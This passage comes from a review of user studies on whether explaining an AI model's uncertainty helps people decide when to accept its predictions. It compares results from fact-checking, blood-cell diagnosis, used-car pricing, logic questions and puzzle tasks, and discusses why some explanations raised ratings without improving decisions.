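| Right predictions accepted | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 39.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people accepted the model's predictions. If it made no difference, differences this large would still arise by chance about one time in six. There was also no sign that either explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right predictions and how often they accepted wrong ones. Participants did rate both explanations as more helpful than the repeated verdict, which is another case of higher ratings without a detectable improvement in decisions.

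People who saw no explanation opened more of the evidence documents (last row of the table), which may be why they decided about as well as the others. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. The explanations may still have saved people some reading.

This was a demanding test of the uncertainty explanation, because every group saw the certainty score and could open the evidence. It measured only what the explanation added to these, and an overseer who has no evidence to read might benefit more. The researchers also balanced the predictions so that high-certainty ones were as likely to be wrong as low-certainty ones, which meant the explanation gave reasons for a score that did not indicate whether a prediction was correct. Participants still accepted 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty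 ones.

The explanations were hard to use. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false with 31% certainty, and the explanation listed one passage that raised the certainty and two that lowered it, including a match between the fragments "expended to" and "invested in building". One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused". In earlier tests by Sun and colleagues, such explanations barely reflected which words changed the model's uncertainty, so even a careful reader might have learned little from them. Warren and colleagues made small edits to the explanations where the model had not followed its instructions, so participants may have seen slightly better ones than the method normally produces.

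The researchers recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect. With about 70 people per group and four wrong predictions per person, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 11 percentage points in the share of wrong predictions people accepted. The observed difference between the uncertainty explanation and no explanation was 3.4 points. Under simple assumptions, confirming a difference that small would take about 800 people per group.

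The participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might respond differently. The option "Do more research" also combines two of an overseer's choices, checking and overriding. Checking a prediction that turns out to be right is not really a mistake.

The results on trust are hard to interpret. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more accepted its predictions more often (correlation 0.425), but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups differed too little for both to be true, so one set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

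Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis reprints this experiment as a chapter. Both publications cover the same 208 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### Five medical experts and nine blood cells

The only study of uncertainty explanations with medical experts tested egRUE (Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate), a method for medical AI by Wang and colleagues. A diagnostic network compresses its input into a short list of numbers, then makes its prediction from that list. egRUE adds a decoder, trained on the same data, that reconstructs the input from the list, and it bases the uncertainty score on the decoder's errors.

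egRUE weights each feature's error by the feature's influence on the diagnosis. To find the weights, it compares the patient with many training examples and multiplies the difference in each feature by the slope of the prediction, then averages the results. The absolute values of these averages, divided by their total, are the weights wⱼ. If xⱼ is a feature's value and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value, the uncertainty score is

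σ = Σⱼ wⱼ × |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|,

and each term of the sum is that feature's attribution. Suppose three features have reconstruction errors of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their attributions are 0.30, 0.04 and 0.03, and the uncertainty is 0.37. The third feature has three times the error of the second but contributes less, because the prediction hardly depends on it.

Wang and colleagues prove that the model's error lies between two fixed multiples of this score. The proof assumes the network's layers are invertible, meaning one could recover the input exactly from the output. A network that compresses its input is not invertible, so the guarantee may not hold in practice.

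In the user study, five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells. Three of the model's predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation, a map of the image regions that contributed to the uncertainty, and reported whether it raised, lowered or did not change their confidence.

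When the experts saw only the score, they agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions. After they saw the explanation, their confidence tended to rise for right predictions and fall for wrong predictions with high uncertainty.

The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the most dangerous kind. In four of those 15 responses, the explanation made the expert more confident in a wrong answer. All four experts commented that this was because the explanation matched what they themselves found uncertain about the cell. An explanation can describe the remaining doubt sensibly even when the answer is wrong, and here the experts seem to have taken a sensible explanation as evidence that the answer was right.

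The favourable results are weak evidence. The study had no control group, so some experts might have changed their minds just from looking at the image again. The researchers asked experts directly whether the explanation had influenced their confidence, which may have encouraged them to report a change. They also didn't record a final decision after the explanation, so the study can't show whether the number of mistaken agreements would have fallen or risen from 12.

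The choice of cases also favoured the method. They included no correct predictions with high uncertainty scores, so participants were always right to lose confidence when the score was high. The study therefore could not detect a problem that would arise in a clinic, where many uncertain predictions are right and an explanation that makes doctors doubt them would lead to unnecessary tests.

### Can people predict when a model will be unsure?

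Earlier studies tested whether explanations help people understand a model's uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE, a counterfactual method that alters an input until the model becomes more certain. They showed each participant an input that made the model uncertain beside a similar one that did not, and asked whether the model would be certain about a new case. The participants were graduate students in machine learning, ten for each way of choosing the similar input. Each answered 18 questions about reoffending and law students' grades.

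| How the researchers chose the "certain" input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual CLUE | 82.2% |
| Selected by another person | 62.2% |
| Selected at random | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient of the uncertainty | 52.8% |

The gradient explanation did worse than a random example. This fits the problem described earlier, that following the gradient can produce a meaningless input. The result is only weak evidence about more elaborate gradient methods, such as integrated gradients or UA-Backprop, because they produce heatmaps rather than altered inputs and nobody has run this test on them.

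The advantage of counterfactual CLUE was much smaller in the workshop version of the paper, where participants saw several examples at once. Among graduate students, seven people with the explanations answered 67% of 24 questions correctly, compared with 61% for eight people without them. Among people recruited online, the scores were 59% with the explanations and 54% without. These differences are little more than one question per person. Antorán and colleagues found a larger difference with handwritten digits, 88% against 67%, but each group had only five people. They had also removed particular shapes from the training data, such as sevens with a dash through the stem, so the model had obvious gaps for people to notice.

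In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test with 180 people recruited online. Half saw predictions of people's incomes, and half saw predictions of which employees would quit. Participants had to pick which of three cases the model would be most confident about. Some got a table of altered cases with the model's confidence in each, some got a graph of how confidence changed with one feature, and a control group got no explanation.

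Both kinds of explanation clearly improved people's answers and raised their trust in the model. The control group saw no information about the model's confidence, so it is unsurprising that the explanations helped. Le and colleagues did not test whether the model deserved the extra trust, and they leave the effect on decisions to future work.

The participants' written comments showed how they misread the explanations. Job levels appeared as numbers, and many people wrongly assumed that confidence must rise or fall steadily with them. That assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 coded mistakes about such features among people who saw the employee tables, and 21 of 27 among those who saw the graphs. Others looked for the example closest to the new case and ignored the trend. When the table showed that the model was confident at a daily rate of 400, one person chose the employee with a rate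 of 247 because it was nearest to 400, although confidence rose as the rate fell.

Predicting a model's uncertainty is a reasonable test for developers, who want to know where the model is weak. Overseers rarely need to predict it, because the uncertainty score is already on the screen. They need to know whether the output is right, and neither of these studies tested how well people could judge that.

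### Splitting the advice by source

Another way to show where a model's doubt comes from is to present its conclusions from each type of input separately. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. An AI model gave overall advice, and half of the participants also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details. Independently of this, half of the participants saw explanations in words.

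One would expect people to be more careful when the photographs and the details pointed in different directions. They were not:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Parts agree, not shown | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Parts agree, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Parts disagree, not shown | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Parts disagree, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Showing people that the model's two conclusions disagreed had no effect, but showing that they agreed made people accept more correct and wrong advice, with a slightly larger increase for wrong advice. The participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although both conclusions came from the same model and could contain the same mistake.

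People accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time when they saw the explanations in words, up from 69.9% without them, with no clear change for wrong advice. People who saw both the explanations and the split advice decided correctly 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. This gain came mostly from accepting more advice, as in the example at the start of this section. The AI model was right about 75% of the listings, so anyone who accepted all of its advice would have done better than either group.

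Mishra and colleagues made the AI model equally accurate whether its parts agreed or not. This let them isolate the effect of the display, but it also meant that participants lost nothing by ignoring disagreement. In a real system, disagreement may well be a sign of error. The participants also never found out which of their decisions were correct, so they couldn't learn what disagreement meant. The result is a reason for caution about displays that show agreement, but it doesn't show whether trained overseers could make good use of disagreement.

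### Information that helps people catch errors

Some kinds of extra information do help. After the study with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues ran two larger studies with 20 students in each group. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI model was right on six of them.

In the first, 100 students worked on visual puzzles. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and those who saw the model's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation in words, a heatmap, or the model's probability for each option made no significant difference. When the model was wrong, the best results came from students who saw the probabilities, which are the simplest way of showing uncertainty. They found the right answer in 37.5% of those cases, compared with 16.2% for students who saw an explanation in words, but the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

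A simple rule would have done better than the students who saw the probabilities, getting 69.5% of answers right against their 60.5%. The rule accepted the model's answer if the model's top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the student's own answer. The researchers worked this out afterwards from the same data, so it shows what might be possible rather than what would happen with new students.

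The second study used questions in logic from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the results were quite different. Eighty students took part:

| | Overall accuracy | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
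| With the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's own explanation helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and it was the only kind of support that raised their accuracy above the model's 60%. The effect on overall accuracy is large. The evidence on correcting errors is less certain because the paper gives identical test statistics for the two measures, and one may be a copying mistake. The explanations were also about the answer rather than the uncertainty, so this is only indirect evidence that explaining why a model is unsure helps people decide.

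The probabilities did not help with the logic questions, probably because, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, the model often gave its answer a very high probability even when that answer was wrong. On the visual puzzles, the model spread its probability over several options, which at least gave the students a sign of uncertainty.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. In its task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI model picks it out from 24 similar ones. The person normally can't see which piece the model chose. In the study, 210 people watched recordings of this task and said what they would do after each of the model's moves. The model picked the wrong piece in almost two thirds of the recorded moves.

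| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Plus the description, with doubt expressed on some wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Plus the description, with doubt expressed when the model's own estimate was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
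| The usual message and the board itself | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

The model's usual message often repeated the person's instruction, and participants who saw only this message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description of the chosen piece let participants compare that piece with the instruction. Adding an expression of doubt helped a lot when the researchers, who knew the right answers, added it only to wrong moves.

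No real system can do that. When doubt was placed according to the model's own uncertainty, participants accepted far fewer right moves and only slightly fewer wrong ones, so they did worse than with the description alone. They reacted to the doubt as one would hope, but on these moves the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. They were also judging recordings, and people working with a live system might have asked questions and learned from the replies.

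### Why the results differ

The explanations that helped gave people something they could check. A student can follow an argument about a logic question and find the faulty step. A person who asked for a pink spiral can see that a description of a blue one doesn't match. In the used-car study, by contrast, the system's conclusions from the photographs and the details showed how it had reached its advice, but gave participants no new information about the car. Mishra and colleagues draw the same distinction and suggest that this is why their participants became more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it.

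This is also why evidence can replace an explanation. The fact-checking explanations pointed to passages in two short documents, which participants could read themselves in a few minutes. An explanation would help more if there were two hundred documents, or if reading them required expertise. No experiment has tested this with explanations of uncertainty.

Even a clear explanation can't help much if the uncertainty score doesn't separate right outputs from wrong ones. The score was uninformative by design in the fact-checking experiment and by accident in the puzzle experiment. In the medical experts' study, by contrast, high uncertainty always meant an error. None of the three studies shows what would happen with an informative but imperfect score, which is what most overseers will have.

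The disappointing results extend beyond explanations of uncertainty. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI assistance in general, which found that assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. The logic questions are not the only exception to this average, so the type of task seems to matter more than whether there is an explanation.

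No study appears to have compared gradient and variance-based explanations of uncertainty by testing them with people. The test of counterfactual CLUE included a simple gradient method but no variance decomposition. egRUE uses gradients for its weights, but the experts in its study saw no other kind of explanation. No study seems to have measured overseers' decisions after showing them Sobol indices or Shapley effects for a model's uncertainty.

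The experiments also gave participants no way to fix the source of the uncertainty, though an explanation should be most valuable when the overseer can do so. In the earlier worked case, the whole saving came from such fixes. Warren's participants could ask for more research but never received its results. Participants in the puzzle study could say they would ask the model to verify its choice, but the model never answered. The medical experts could not request a sharper image of a blood cell.
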